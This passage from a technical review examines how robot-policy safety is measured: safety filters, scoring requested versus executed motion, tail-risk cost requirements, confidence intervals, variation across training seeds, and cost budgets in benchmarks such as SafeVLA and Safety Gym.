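| Command after clipping | 0.20 m/s towards the shelf | None | 0 |
| Resulting motion | The gripper hits the shelf at 260 N and pushes a salt shaker 6 mm | Force, displacement | 2 |

The first two records can show only a speed violation, because a command contains no contact force. The evaluator has to simulate the contact that a request would have caused in order to score it.

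In SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues score the simulator's state, so the penalty depends on the resulting motion. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, a study of ways to choose a policy's actions more safely, also compares each commanded movement with the movement that followed. It flags movements more than 20% larger or smaller than commanded, and separates these from collisions and clamped motions. With a log of these comparisons, an engineer can tell whether an arm hit a shelf because of the command or because the controller overshot.

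### How controllers and filters change an action

Clipping replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. If the software clips each direction separately, the gripper changes course. A request of 1.4 forwards and 0.7 to the left becomes 1.0 and 0.7, so over 10 cm of forward travel the gripper drifts 7 cm sideways instead of 5 cm. It can then enter a hazard zone that the requested path would have missed. Scaling the whole action down to 1.0 and 0.5 keeps the gripper on the requested path.

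A controller saturates when the motors cannot deliver what a command requires. The arm then lags and may still be beside the pan when the policy's next actions begin. A simulated cap on motor torque can also keep a torque cost at zero, as may have happened in SafeVLA-Bench. An inverse-kinematics controller can have a similar effect at a joint limit. If it holds one joint still while moving the others, the joint angles stay within their limits but the gripper leaves its path.

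Imperfect execution can raise the cost without any change to the policy. In one test, *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* multiplied each commanded movement by a random factor, usually within 10% of 1. The average episode cost of an unmodified policy on a household fetching task was 4.33 with these errors and 3.63 without them. The study gives no confidence interval for this difference, so chance may explain part of it.

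Safety filters change actions deliberately. A common type looks for the permitted command nearest to the requested one:

u_safe = argmin over u of ‖u − u_vla‖², subject to ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u_vla is the policy's action, and ‖u − u_vla‖² measures how far a candidate command u departs from it. The state x describes the gripper and the obstacle. The barrier function h(x) is a safety margin, positive when the two are apart and negative when they overlap, and ḣ is its rate of change under u. The function α limits how fast the margin may shrink, and that limit falls to zero as the margin does.

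*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) uses this method in AEGIS, the filter from the earlier *SafeDojo* comparison, with α(h) = 10h. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and h is the distance to it, the gripper may approach at up to 0.2 m/s from 2 cm away and 0.1 m/s from 1 cm away. An action of 1 again means 0.2 m/s. If the policy requests 1.0 forwards and 0.3 sideways at 1 cm, the filter reduces the forward action to 0.5 and leaves the sideways action unchanged. The gripper then covers half the remaining distance in each 50-millisecond step, so it keeps getting closer but never reaches the obstacle.

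This guarantee covers the command. It covers the robot's real motion only if the low-level controller follows the commanded velocity closely enough, according to *VLPSA*, which applies a similar filter to the whole arm.

### AEGIS on SafeLIBERO

AEGIS works on top of an existing policy without retraining it. A vision-language model identifies the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, and an object detector locates it in the camera image. Depth measurements then give its position and shape. The software encloses the obstacle and the gripper in separate ellipsoids and uses the distance between them as h.

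Hu and colleagues tested it on SafeLIBERO, which they built because objects in the original LIBERO tasks rarely get in the arm's way. They took 16 tasks from four LIBERO suites and made two versions of each, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the robot's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 episodes with different object positions, for a total of 1,600. A collision does not end the episode. The table gives the results for the policy π₀.₅ when it controlled both the position and the orientation of the gripper.

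| Suite | Collision-free, no filter | Collision-free, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

On three suites the filter improved both safety and success. Hu and colleagues explain that collisions often ruin the task, for instance when a fallen obstacle hides the target. But on the Long suite, success fell by 8 points. They observe that avoiding an obstacle can take the robot to positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and it may not recover from them. This could explain the drop, but when the policy controlled only the gripper's position, success on the same suite rose from 35.8% to 43.8%.

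The robot still hit something in 31.1% of the filtered episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception, because the system sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. AEGIS also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things. An evaluator should therefore not score commands with the filter's own map of the scene, because a rollout in which the forearm sweeps a carton off the table would then count as having no violation.

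VLPSA covers the whole arm and any object it holds, and it raised π₀.₅'s collision-free rate on SafeLIBERO from 23.1% without the filter to 91.2% with it. Hu and colleagues reported 17.1% for unfiltered π₀.₅, so part of the gap between the two filters may come from differences in test setup.

Neither column for AEGIS gives the share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions. The averages are consistent with any share from 36.4% to 67.5%. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which tests another filter on SafeLIBERO, reports this share.

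### A lower cost from an unfinished episode

A component can also change a policy's behaviour by re-ranking the actions that the policy already considers likely. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* compares three such decoders on fixed SafeVLA checkpoints, one tuned for task performance and one trained for safety. The tests use Safety-CHORES, with 160 episodes of picking up an object, 200 of finding one and 172 of fetching one. Within each setting, all methods use the same episodes and random seeds. These are the results for fetching:

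| Decoder | Success, task-tuned | Cost, task-tuned | Steps, task-tuned | Success, safety-trained | Cost, safety-trained | Steps, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 15.05 | 133.8 | 57.0% | 3.47 | 114.4 |
| RCD | 30.8% | 2.97 | 96.3 | 36.6% | 1.74 | 108.4 |
| VICS-G | 51.2% | 10.78 | 133.0 | 55.8% | 3.01 | 114.1 |
| VICS-S | 52.3% | 8.12 | 135.9 | 58.7% | 4.79 | 125.7 |

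RCD, which weighs an action's likelihood against its immediate risk, has the lowest cost by far, but it shortens episodes and turns many successes into failures. In one object-search episode, the unmodified policy failed with a cost of 23, RCD stopped early with a cost of 3, and VICS-G found the object with a cost of 11.

After a collision, RCD's risk score penalizes every movement for the recent cost but not the action that ends the episode, which suggests why RCD stops. VICS-G uses the same risk score but intervenes only at certain moments, such as when the policy is about to repeat a failed move. On fetching tasks, it also substitutes the episode-ending action only if the target is visible and, where the distance is known, within 1.2 m. In all six combinations of task and checkpoint, VICS-G lowered the average cost, by 1.9–57.5%, while success stayed within 2.5 points of the unmodified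 policy's.

Early stopping explains only part of RCD's advantage. On fetching with the task-tuned checkpoint, RCD's episodes were 28% shorter, and its cost per step was also 73% lower. The per-step comparison may still overstate RCD's advantage, because the steps it skipped could include the riskiest part of the task, when the robot reaches for the object.

### Scoring the system or the policy

Someone deciding whether to deploy a robot should use the cost of the resulting motion, because that motion determines whether a person standing next to the arm is hurt, whatever the policy requested. There is also a theoretical case for treating the policy and the filter as one system. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a suitable filter converges to the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. The filter must prevent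 every violation, restrict the agent as little as possible, and stay in place after training. In such a system, an unsafe request does no harm, so charging for it would penalise a policy that works as designed.

The case for scoring requests is that filters fail, and operators sometimes remove or replace them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained with a filter may depend on it and perform poorly without it. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tests for this by running each trained policy for 100 episodes with the filter off. Among the policies that controlled acceleration, only two collided in the training scenes, and both had been trained without OSFD, a component of the method.

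*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents needed an average of 170 corrections from their safeguard. Agents trained with a small penalty for needing correction needed about one. If the safeguard works, a safety cost based only on the resulting motion is zero for both groups, although only the second would be likely to stay safe without it.

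The actions a policy requests under a filter do not show what it would do alone, because the filter affects which states the policy reaches. Suppose an evaluator counts a request as unsafe if executing it exactly would put Policy A's gripper inside the pan's 10 cm zone at the next step. The counts for the filtered runs are invented.

| Policy A | Steps with an unsafe request | Steps in the zone |
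|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12 | 12 |
| Filter that stops the gripper at the edge | 60 | 0 |
| Filter that lifts the gripper over the pan | 2 | 0 |

With the first filter, the policy keeps pushing the gripper against the edge of the zone, repeating its unsafe command for three seconds. With the second, the gripper soon reaches a place where the policy's normal motion is safe. Neither count, 60 or 2, is a good estimate of the 12 steps that the policy spends in the zone without a filter.

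Training a policy with a safety filter in place makes the problem worse. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to avoid triggering unnecessary overrides. The actions they request may look safe only because they fit that particular filter.

### Paired rollouts with the filter on and off

The most direct way to separate the policy's contribution from the filter's is to run each episode twice from the same starting state and random seed, once with the filter and once without. Bolla (2026) did this for several VLA policies in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, using safety rules that mostly follow SafeVLA-Bench.

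Bolla's filter saves the simulator's state before each decision, simulates the policy's proposed chunk of ten actions, and restores the state. If the chunk breaks no rule, the robot executes its first five actions. Otherwise the filter simulates 15 other chunks from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two fallback motions, a straight lift and a lift away from the nearest object that isn't the target. The simulation also shows what force a requested contact would have caused, so evaluators can score the request.

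For π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10, Bolla's totals imply the following outcomes for 200 pairs:

| | Safe with the filter | Unsafe with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without the filter | 138 | 3 |
| Unsafe without the filter | 50 | 9 |

The filter raised the safety rate from 70.5% to 94.0%, but those rates alone don't show that three rollouts became unsafe. Hu and colleagues' averages for AEGIS likewise don't show how often the filter caused a collision in an episode that would have had none. The averages would be the same whether this happened in none or all of the 17.1% of episodes that were collision-free without the filter, as long as it made correspondingly more of the other episodes collision-free.

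If a rollout is safe without the filter and unsafe with it, the filter did not necessarily cause the violation. Once the filter changes one action, the policy sees different images, and the two rollouts can diverge. Some pairs differ even before that. On RoboCasa tasks, only 107 of Bolla's 150 pairs had the same first decision in both runs, and the main results for those tasks use only those 107. To estimate how often outcomes change by chance, an evaluator can run the unfiltered policy twice from each seed.

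For the unfiltered run on RoboCasa, Bolla kept the filter's simulation on but did not let the filter act. An evaluator who logs the filter's predictions in such a run can count the unsafe requests the policy makes in states it reached by itself. This count is a much better guide to the policy's own behaviour than the requests the policy makes while the filter is active.

#### How often and how far the filter intervenes

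Bolla's filter overrode π₀.₅ at 4.9% of decisions on LIBERO-10 and 3.6% on LIBERO-Spatial. Some other studies report an intervention rate, including *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which lists it next to collisions and task success. A low rate suggests that the policy rarely needs correction, but the rate also depends on the filter. With α(h) = 10h, the barrier filter in the earlier example begins to slow a gripper moving at 0.2 m/s when the gripper is 2 cm from the obstacle. With α(h) = 2h, the filter begins at 10 cm, so the same policy triggers many more interventions.

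The size of the corrections matters too. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares filters that replace an unsafe action outright with filters that project it onto the nearest safe one. Replacement led to fewer interventions, but each one altered the action more. For commands in the same units, the average correction is

m = (1/n) Σ ‖u_safe − u_vla‖

where the sum covers the n steps on which the filter intervened. In the earlier example, cutting the forward command from 1.0 to 0.5 is a correction of 0.5, which shortens the movement in that step by 5 mm. A policy that needs many corrections of this size is easier to trust without its filter than one that needs a few corrections of 10 cm, although its intervention rate is higher.

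Even with these measurements, it may be impossible to divide the credit exactly. Bolla's full filter improved safety on LIBERO-10 by 23.5 points. Choosing only among the policy's own chunks, without the fallback motions, improved it by 14 points, and using only the fallbacks improved it by 20. These separate gains add up to more than 23.5 points because either method alone would have made many of the same rollouts safe. The policy deserves some credit for proposing safe alternatives, but at 44% of the decisions where its first choice was unsafe, none of 64 sampled chunks was safe.

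The filter also had perfect knowledge of the scene when it achieved this improvement. When Bolla added position errors with a median of 3.18 mm, the filter lost 70% of its benefit on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. It was too slow for a real robot, since it took 5–8 seconds on average to handle an unsafe chunk, while the robot executes five actions in 0.25 seconds. A safety score from such a test does not apply to the same policy with cameras and a faster filter.

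#### Violations caused by the filter

A component added for safety can make a policy less safe. VICS-S, which adds hand-written task rules to the re-ranking, raised the safety-trained checkpoint's average cost on fetching by 38%. Episodes were 10% longer and the cost per step rose by 26%, so the extra length explains only part of the increase. With Bolla's filter, at most seven rollouts went from safe to unsafe for any combination of policy and benchmark.

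Suppose a safety filter makes the robot lift Policy A's cup over the pan, and the robot knocks a jar off the shelf above and breaks it. The breakage counts toward the system's cost because the robot caused it. If the jar stays on the shelf in a simulation of the action Policy A originally requested, the evaluator should charge the breakage to the filter when comparing policies. The same simulation shows the gripper entering the pan's zone, and that violation still counts against Policy A.

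## Averages and rare severe rollouts

A set of rollouts can meet a limit on average cost even if a few of them are severe. Other requirements limit severe rollouts more directly, and they can reverse the ranking of two policies whose average costs are nearly equal.

### Four requirements on a set of rollouts

Let X be the cost of a randomly chosen rollout and d a limit on that cost.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
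|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] ≤ d | The average rollout costs at most d |
| Chance | P(X > d) ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of rollouts cost more than d |
| CVaR | CVaR_q(X) ≤ d | The worst fraction q of rollouts cost at most d on average |
| Every rollout | P(X > d) = 0 | No rollout costs more than d |

CVaR is short for conditional value at risk. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, define it with a cut-off ν. In terms of the tail fraction q, their formula is

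CVaR_q(X) = min over ν of ( ν + E[max(0, X − ν)] / q )

When q is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As q shrinks, it approaches the highest cost.

Suppose an evaluator runs two policies 100 times each. Policy C has a constraint-violation cost of 5 in every rollout. Policy D has a cost of 0 in 95 rollouts and 90 in each of the other five.

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 5 | 4.5 |
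| Rollouts with any cost | 100% | 5% |
| Rollouts that cost more than 25 | 0% | 5% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 5 | 90 |
| Highest cost | 5 | 90 |

D looks safer in the first two rows, and C looks safer in the other three. The choice of q makes little difference here, because D's tail mean stays above 5 until q reaches 90%. A chance limit does not measure how far a rollout's cost exceeds the threshold. If D's five severe rollouts cost 900 each instead of 90, 5% of its rollouts would still exceed 25, but the mean of its worst 5% would rise from 90 to 900.

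The right requirement depends on how harm grows with cost. Suppose each unit of cost is one step in the zone around the hot pan at 20 Hz. Policy C spends a quarter of a second there in every rollout, while Policy D usually stays out but spends 4.5 seconds there in five rollouts. If heat damages the cup only after two seconds, C never damages it and D damages it in 5% of rollouts. If the zone surrounds raw chicken instead, a single step may contaminate the gripper, so C could cause harm in every rollout and D in only 5%. The mean is the right measure when harm is proportional to cost, as it might be for wear on a joint.

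A policy's average cost can stay within a limit even when some of its rollouts far exceed that limit. In *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated vehicles with a cost budget of 25. On a racing track, three cars trained with CPPOPID, a Lagrangian method, had an average cost of 23.16. But 15.3% of their rollouts had costs above 25 and 8.7% had costs above 100, so the worst 5% averaged more than four times the budget.

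The mean cost and the chance of a high cost also ranked some of their methods differently. One method had a mean cost of 36.0 and exceeded 25 in 24.7% of rollouts, while another had a mean of 59.3 but exceeded 25 in 18.7%. None of the cars whose progress they measured completed any of the track's seven stages, and cars that drove further tended to have higher costs. These figures are therefore poor evidence of which method drives more safely.

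### Methods that limit every rollout

Sootla and colleagues argue that some tasks need a limit on every rollout. Landing an aircraft safely with probability 0.99, for example, may not be good enough. Their method, Sauté RL, lets the policy see how much of its budget remains. In their experiments, which do not discount safety costs, the remaining budget is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ, with z₀ = d

where cₜ is the safety cost at step t. A policy with a budget of 25 that has already spent 20 steps in a hazard zone knows that it has 5 left, so it can become more careful. Once z falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal task cost at every step.

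Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the optimal policy keeps every rollout within budget. A training algorithm, however, has to use a finite penalty. When Sootla and colleagues trained a robot to balance a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying rollouts with high safety costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers, which they attribute to numerical problems in training.

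On the same pendulum, two methods that limit the average cost, TRPO-Lag and CPO, learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but some rollouts were about as unsafe as those of a policy trained without any limit. This can happen even when the simulator has no randomness. For a household robot, Policy D's 5% could mean a severe rollout on one in twenty attempts in each kitchen, or on every attempt in one kitchen out of twenty. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by repeating rollouts from the same starting scene with different random seeds.

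On Safety Gym tasks, Sauté RL kept all but a few rollouts within budget. A method with a CVaR limit did reasonably well on those tasks but failed on a task with a reaching arm, and Sootla and colleagues conclude that a CVaR limit can still leave many outliers. This evidence is hard to interpret because they set their CVaR parameter α to 0.01, which under their formula averages the worst 99% of rollouts and so is almost the ordinary mean. They probably intended the worst 1%, since they describe the method as an approximation to limiting every rollout.

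Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set a stricter goal, which is that no rollout should have any cost at all:

P( cₜ > 0 at some step t ) = 0

They accept positive limits for things like battery use or wear, but not for collisions between a robot and the people near it. Policy C meets Sootla and colleagues' requirement with d = 25 but fails with a limit of zero. At that limit, the mean, CVaR and every-rollout requirements are equivalent. Costs cannot be negative, so their mean is zero only if the probability of a rollout with a positive cost is zero. Wagner and colleagues use this equivalence to apply existing algorithms for mean limits to the stricter problem.

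### SafeVLA's worst rollouts

SafeVLA provides the best evidence in this literature on severe rollouts of VLA policies. Zhang and colleagues limited only the mean cost in training and left CVaR to future work, but the safety-trained policy's worst rollouts improved too. None of its rollouts in their plot of test costs had a cost above 10, and its highest cost was 1/35 of the highest for FLaRe, the policy tuned for task performance. If its highest cost was close to 10, FLaRe's was around 350.

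The paper describes the plot as covering all test rollouts, but it more likely covers only object search, where the average cost was 1.854 and the test set had 200 houses. A plot of all rollouts would be hard to reconcile with the policy's average of 8.084 on fetching tasks, because reaching that average without any rollout above 10 would require at least 62% of fetching rollouts to cost more than 5.

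Finding no rollout above 10 in 200 does not prove that such rollouts never happen. If each rollout independently has a probability p of exceeding 10, the chance of seeing none in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

Even if none of 200 rollouts is severe, the true rate of severe rollouts could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. Each episode can last 600 steps, so a robot that kept hitting the same wall could have a cost near 600. If 1.5% of rollouts were like that, they would add 9 to the average cost, almost five times the 1.854 that Zhang and colleagues measured. Nothing in their results suggests such rollouts exist, but at that rate a sample of 200 would contain none about 5% of the time.

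The ratio of 1/35 is less informative, because it compares a single rollout from each policy. A maximum can only rise as testing continues. If rollouts are independent, the chance that the next one exceeds the maximum after 200 tests is at most 1 in 201, but the old maximum doesn't indicate how high the new one would be. Reporting the share of rollouts above several costs, such as 5, 10, 25 and 100, would describe the tail better. The plot is still good evidence that safety training reduced severe rollouts under these test conditions, because the two policies' distributions differ so much.

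### How an average over tasks weights them

Zhang and colleagues' main result is an average cost reduction of 83.58% compared with FLaRe. They do not show how they combined the three tasks, but the figure matches the reduction in summed costs, from 62.796 to 10.31. Summing weights each task's percentage reduction by FLaRe's cost on that task, so high-cost tasks count more, as in Tayal and Nambi's results. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

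| Task | Reduction in cost | Weight in the summed result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 85.0% | 20% |
| Picking up an object | 94.7% | 11% |
| Fetching an object | 81.4% | 69% |

Averaging the three percentage reductions with equal weight gives about 87%. Both methods are valid. A sum suits a household where the robot does each task equally often and every unit of cost is equally bad. An average of percentages gives halving a small cost the same weight as halving a large one.

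How an evaluator combines costs across tasks can affect rankings as well as percentages. FLaRe had a lower cost than SPOC-DINOv2, the imitation-trained policy, on object search and picking up. But SPOC-DINOv2 had a much lower cost on fetching, so its total across the three tasks was 37.762, compared with 62.796 for FLaRe. SPOC-DINOv2 therefore ranks as safer by total cost, although FLaRe had the lower cost on more tasks.

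The paper also gives two values for the safety-trained policy's cost on fetching under normal conditions. The main results table has 8.084, and a table of tests with altered colours, lighting and materials has 8.984. Both values appear to have been used in later calculations, since the headline reduction requires 8.084 and the average increase of 2.164 in the altered tests requires 8.984. The discrepancy has little effect on the headline reduction, which would fall to 82.1% with 8.984. It has more effect on the altered tests, where a baseline of 8.084 would raise the average increase to 3.064.

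### How many rollouts are enough

An observed violation rate needs an interval around it, because a different set of rollouts would have given a different rate. The Wilson interval works well even when violations are rare:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of rollouts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Policy D's 5 severe rollouts in 100, the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. For zero violations in 200, the upper limit is 1.9%, the figure used earlier for the torque rule. That limit is slightly above the 1.5% from the 3/n rule because a Wilson interval allows for error in both directions.

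Mean costs usually need another method, such as a bootstrap interval, because a few large values can dominate them. The evaluator draws 100 rollouts at random from the 100 recorded, allowing repeats, and computes their mean. After doing this 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. For Policy D, this range is 0.9 to 9. Policy C's mean of 5 lies well inside it, so 100 rollouts are not enough to establish that D has the lower mean. Estimating D's mean to within 0.5 would take about 5,900 rollouts.

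A bootstrap resamples only the costs observed in the test. Policy C's interval therefore runs from 5 to 5, which looks exact, but under the 3/n rule up to 3% of its rollouts could have a different cost. The problem is worse in the tail. The bootstrap interval for policy D's worst-5% mean runs from 18 to 90, and it cannot extend above 90 even if a future rollout could have a much higher cost.

Small test sets can miss the tail altogether. The last column of the table assumes that D's true rate of severe rollouts is 5%.

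| Rollouts | Highest plausible rate after zero events (3/n) | Rollouts in the worst 5% | Chance of seeing none of D's severe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1 | 36% |
| 50 | 6% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 | Practically zero |

With 20 rollouts, more than a third of evaluators would record a mean of 0 for Policy D, with a bootstrap interval from 0 to 0. It takes about 3,000 rollouts without a severe one to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are severe. At ten seconds each, that is more than eight hours of robot motion, not counting scene resets. Simulation requires far fewer resources, but it can only reveal the severe events that the simulator models.

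All these calculations assume that rollouts are independent and come from the conditions the evaluator cares about. Tetteh and Fleming found that a driving simulator kept information from earlier episodes, so one rollout's result could depend on earlier ones. They fixed this by starting a new simulator for every episode and holding the traffic constant. Repeating five episodes then gave identical costs. This makes a test reproducible, but running the same 50 episodes four times would still give only 50 independent rollouts. Their test scenes for that simulator also came from the pool used in training, so their intervals do not apply to unfamiliar roads.

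Sootla and colleagues' test results don't establish their claim that their pendulum policies were safe "with probability 1". They trained with five seeds and tested on 100 rollouts. If they ran 100 rollouts for each seed and saw no violations in all 500, a violation rate of up to 0.6% would still be plausible. Their proof supports probability one only for the ideal policy with an infinite penalty.

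### When training again gives a different policy

A training seed sets the random choices made while a policy learns, such as which actions it tries, so training the same method with different seeds can produce policies with different costs. Tetteh and Fleming trained CPPOPID with three seeds and ran each policy 20 times on the racing track. The three policies' mean costs were 4.95, 46.95 and 34.95.

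Twenty rollouts per policy are too few to be sure that one run produced a much safer car than the others, though those numbers make it seem so. The policy with a mean of 4.95 had no rollouts with a cost above 100, while the policy with a mean of 46.95 had three. The Wilson intervals for those rates, 0–16% and 5–36%, overlap. A single rollout with a cost of 500 also adds 25 to a mean over 20 rollouts. When Tetteh and Fleming used 50 rollouts per policy, the standard deviation of the three means fell from 17.7 to 9.75. The overall average fell from 28.95, above the budget of 25, to 23.16, below it.

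Two sources of variation contribute to such an average. If an evaluator trains S policies and runs each one n times, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²_seed / S + σ²_rollout / (S · n)

where σ²_seed measures how much the policies' true mean costs differ, and σ²_rollout how much the cost varies between rollouts of one policy. More rollouts per policy shrink only the second term. Reducing the first requires more training runs, which are far more expensive.

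The two sources are easier to see in Tetteh and Fleming's results for another method, PPO-Lagrangian with added feedback from a vision-language model. They tested the method's three trained policies on two separate sets of 50 starting scenes.

| Training seed | Mean cost, first set | Mean cost, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 46.44 | 29.70 |
| 123 | 17.98 | 12.10 |
| 456 | 54.48 | 25.88 |
| Average | 39.63 | 22.56 |

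The policies are the same in both columns, so the differences across each row come from the rollouts. These differences are large enough to move the average from well above the budget to below it. The policy from seed 123 had the lowest cost both times, while the other two swapped places, which suggests that the seed 123 policy is safer. With only three policies, however, the same one would have the lowest cost in both tests a third of the time by chance.

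When comparing training methods, an evaluator should treat each training run, not each rollout, as an independent result. On a driving task with dense traffic, Tetteh and Fleming trained ten policies with the vision-language feedback and ten without it, and ran each policy 50 times. With the feedback, the share of rollouts that had a constraint-violation cost above 100 fell by 12.2 percentage points, from 31.6% to 19.4%. A bootstrap that resampled training runs gave a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points for this reduction. Treating all 500 rollouts per method as independent would give a narrower interval, roughly 7 to 18 points, because it ignores the differences between policies.

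Even the wider interval may be too narrow. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second group of policies with the feedback, using the same settings. On the four seeds the groups shared, the share of rollouts above 100 differed between them by 11.5 points, almost as much as the reported improvement. Tetteh and Fleming therefore consider the direction of the effect detectable but its size imprecise.

Many comparisons use even fewer training runs. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so an exact one-sided permutation test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference.

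In SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues report the safety-trained policy's average object-search cost as 1.854, 1.920 and 1.770 in different tables. If these are repeated tests of one trained policy, its average cost barely changes between tests, but a second training run could still produce a policy with a different average.

A researcher choosing a training method needs to know how its policies vary between seeds. Someone installing a robot will use only one policy, so an average over several others can be misleading. In the 50-rollout test, CPPOPID's average met the budget, but two of its three policies exceeded it.

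## How the cost budget decides which policies count as safe

Whether a policy counts as safe depends on how its average cost compares with a budget. Papers use "threshold" both for this budget and for the limit that defines a violation at a single step. Zhang and colleagues use "cost threshold" to mean the highest episode cost a policy may average, while Fan and colleagues use "threshold" for limits such as 200 N of contact force or 15° of tilt. Both the budget and the single-step limits affect which policies look safe.

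### Two cut-offs with one name

In the kitchen example, the violation threshold is the radius of the pan's zone. With a radius of 10 cm, Policy A has an episode cost of 13 and Policy B has a cost of 40. With a radius of 8 cm, Policy A's cost is 7 and Policy B's is 0. The columns show four possible budgets.

| Zone radius | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 25 | Budget 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | Neither passes | Neither passes | A passes | Both pass |
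| 8 cm | B passes | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |

As the budget rises, policies pass in order of cost, starting with the lowest. With a 10 cm zone, policy A passes under every budget that policy B passes. Changing the zone's radius changes the costs, so it can reverse the order in which policies pass.

Readers can apply any budget to a published average cost, but to apply a different violation threshold they need the recordings, or at least the distance or force at each step. A paper that reports costs without a budget therefore omits less than one that reports a verdict without its violation thresholds.

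### Safety Gym's fixed budget

Ray and colleagues give no reason to think that lowering the cost further stops mattering below their budget of 25. That budget works well enough for comparing learning algorithms, since every algorithm faces the same limit.

To average results over environments, they compare each agent with PPO, the algorithm that ignores costs. An agent's normalised return is its return divided by PPO's. Its normalised violation is

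M = max(0, J − d) / max(ε, J_PPO − d)

where J is the agent's average episode cost, J_PPO is PPO's, d is the budget, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An agent within budget scores 0, and one that exceeds the budget by as much as PPO does scores 1.

This score depends heavily on how unsafe PPO is. In the Safety-Gymnasium results of Ji and colleagues, PPO had a cost of 48.20 on the PointGoal1 task and 398.81 on CarButton1. An agent with a cost of 35 exceeds the budget by 10 on either task, but its normalised violation would be 0.43 on the first and 0.03 on the second. If someone retrained PPO and got an agent with a higher cost, every other agent's violation score would improve even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Ji and colleagues avoid this by dividing the cost by the budget, so that 35 becomes 1.4 on both tasks and anything above 1 fails.

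Averaging can also hide a failure in a single environment. Ray and colleagues ask that the average violation be zero "or within noise of zero". PPO with a Lagrangian penalty averaged 0.026 over the 18 environments, which looks close, but an agent could get the same average by meeting the budget in 17 environments and exceeding it in the other by 47% of PPO's excess. Counting the environments in which the agent meets the budget would reveal such a failure.

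An agent can also pass without doing anything useful. With Doggo, the four-legged robot, the penalised version of PPO had an average violation of 0.021 and a normalised return of 0.0. Because every agent over budget ranks below every agent within it, a robot that has zero return at a cost of 24 ranks above one that completes the whole task at a cost of 26.

A single budget is also much stricter on some tasks than on others. The lowest PPO cost that Ji and colleagues report is 32.70, on two Doggo tasks, and one of the highest is 959.76, for the Humanoid with a speed limit. A budget of 25 is 76% of the first cost and less than 3% of the second. The two tasks are therefore barely comparable as tests of how much an algorithm can reduce unsafe behaviour.

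### SafeVLA's budget as a share of a baseline

Zhang and colleagues set the budget for each task at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, the policy tuned only for task performance, reached by the end of training. On object search, FLaRe's cost converged to 11.598, so the budget is 2.32. They write that setting the budget this way is common practice in safe reinforcement learning and avoids arbitrary absolute values.

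The main results give the success rate and average episode cost of nine policies. FLaRe-RS is a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs from the reward. The SPOC policies learned from demonstrations and differ in the network that processes their images, and two of them also receive the correct object detections from the simulator. Poliformer learned navigation from scratch by reinforcement learning.

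| Policy | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 86.5% | 1.854 | 92.8% | 0.372 | 63.7% | 8.084 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.356 | 91.2% | 7.076 | 60.5% | 43.364 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0% | 4.755 | 91.8% | 7.496 | 45.0% | 18.190 |
| SPOC-DINOv2 | 43.0% | 13.504 | 86.0% | 10.288 | 14.0% | 13.970 |
| SPOC-SigLip-S | 58.4% | 14.618 | 88.3% | 6.111 | 14.0% | 32.413 |
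| SPOC-SigLip-L | 38.0% | 17.594 | 83.0% | 5.713 | 13.5% | 41.391 |
| SPOC-SigLip-S, detections given | 81.5% | 23.544 | 90.0% | 13.912 | 59.7% | 40.114 |
| SPOC-SigLip-L, detections given | 84.9% | 17.497 | 91.8% | 3.888 | 56.1% | 26.607 |
| Poliformer | 80.4% | 9.218 | – | – | – | – |

The next table applies three budgets to the average object-search costs above to show which policies pass. Zhang and colleagues do not report these pass results.

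| Share of FLaRe's converged cost | Budget | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.16 | None |
| 20% | 2.32 | Safety-trained |
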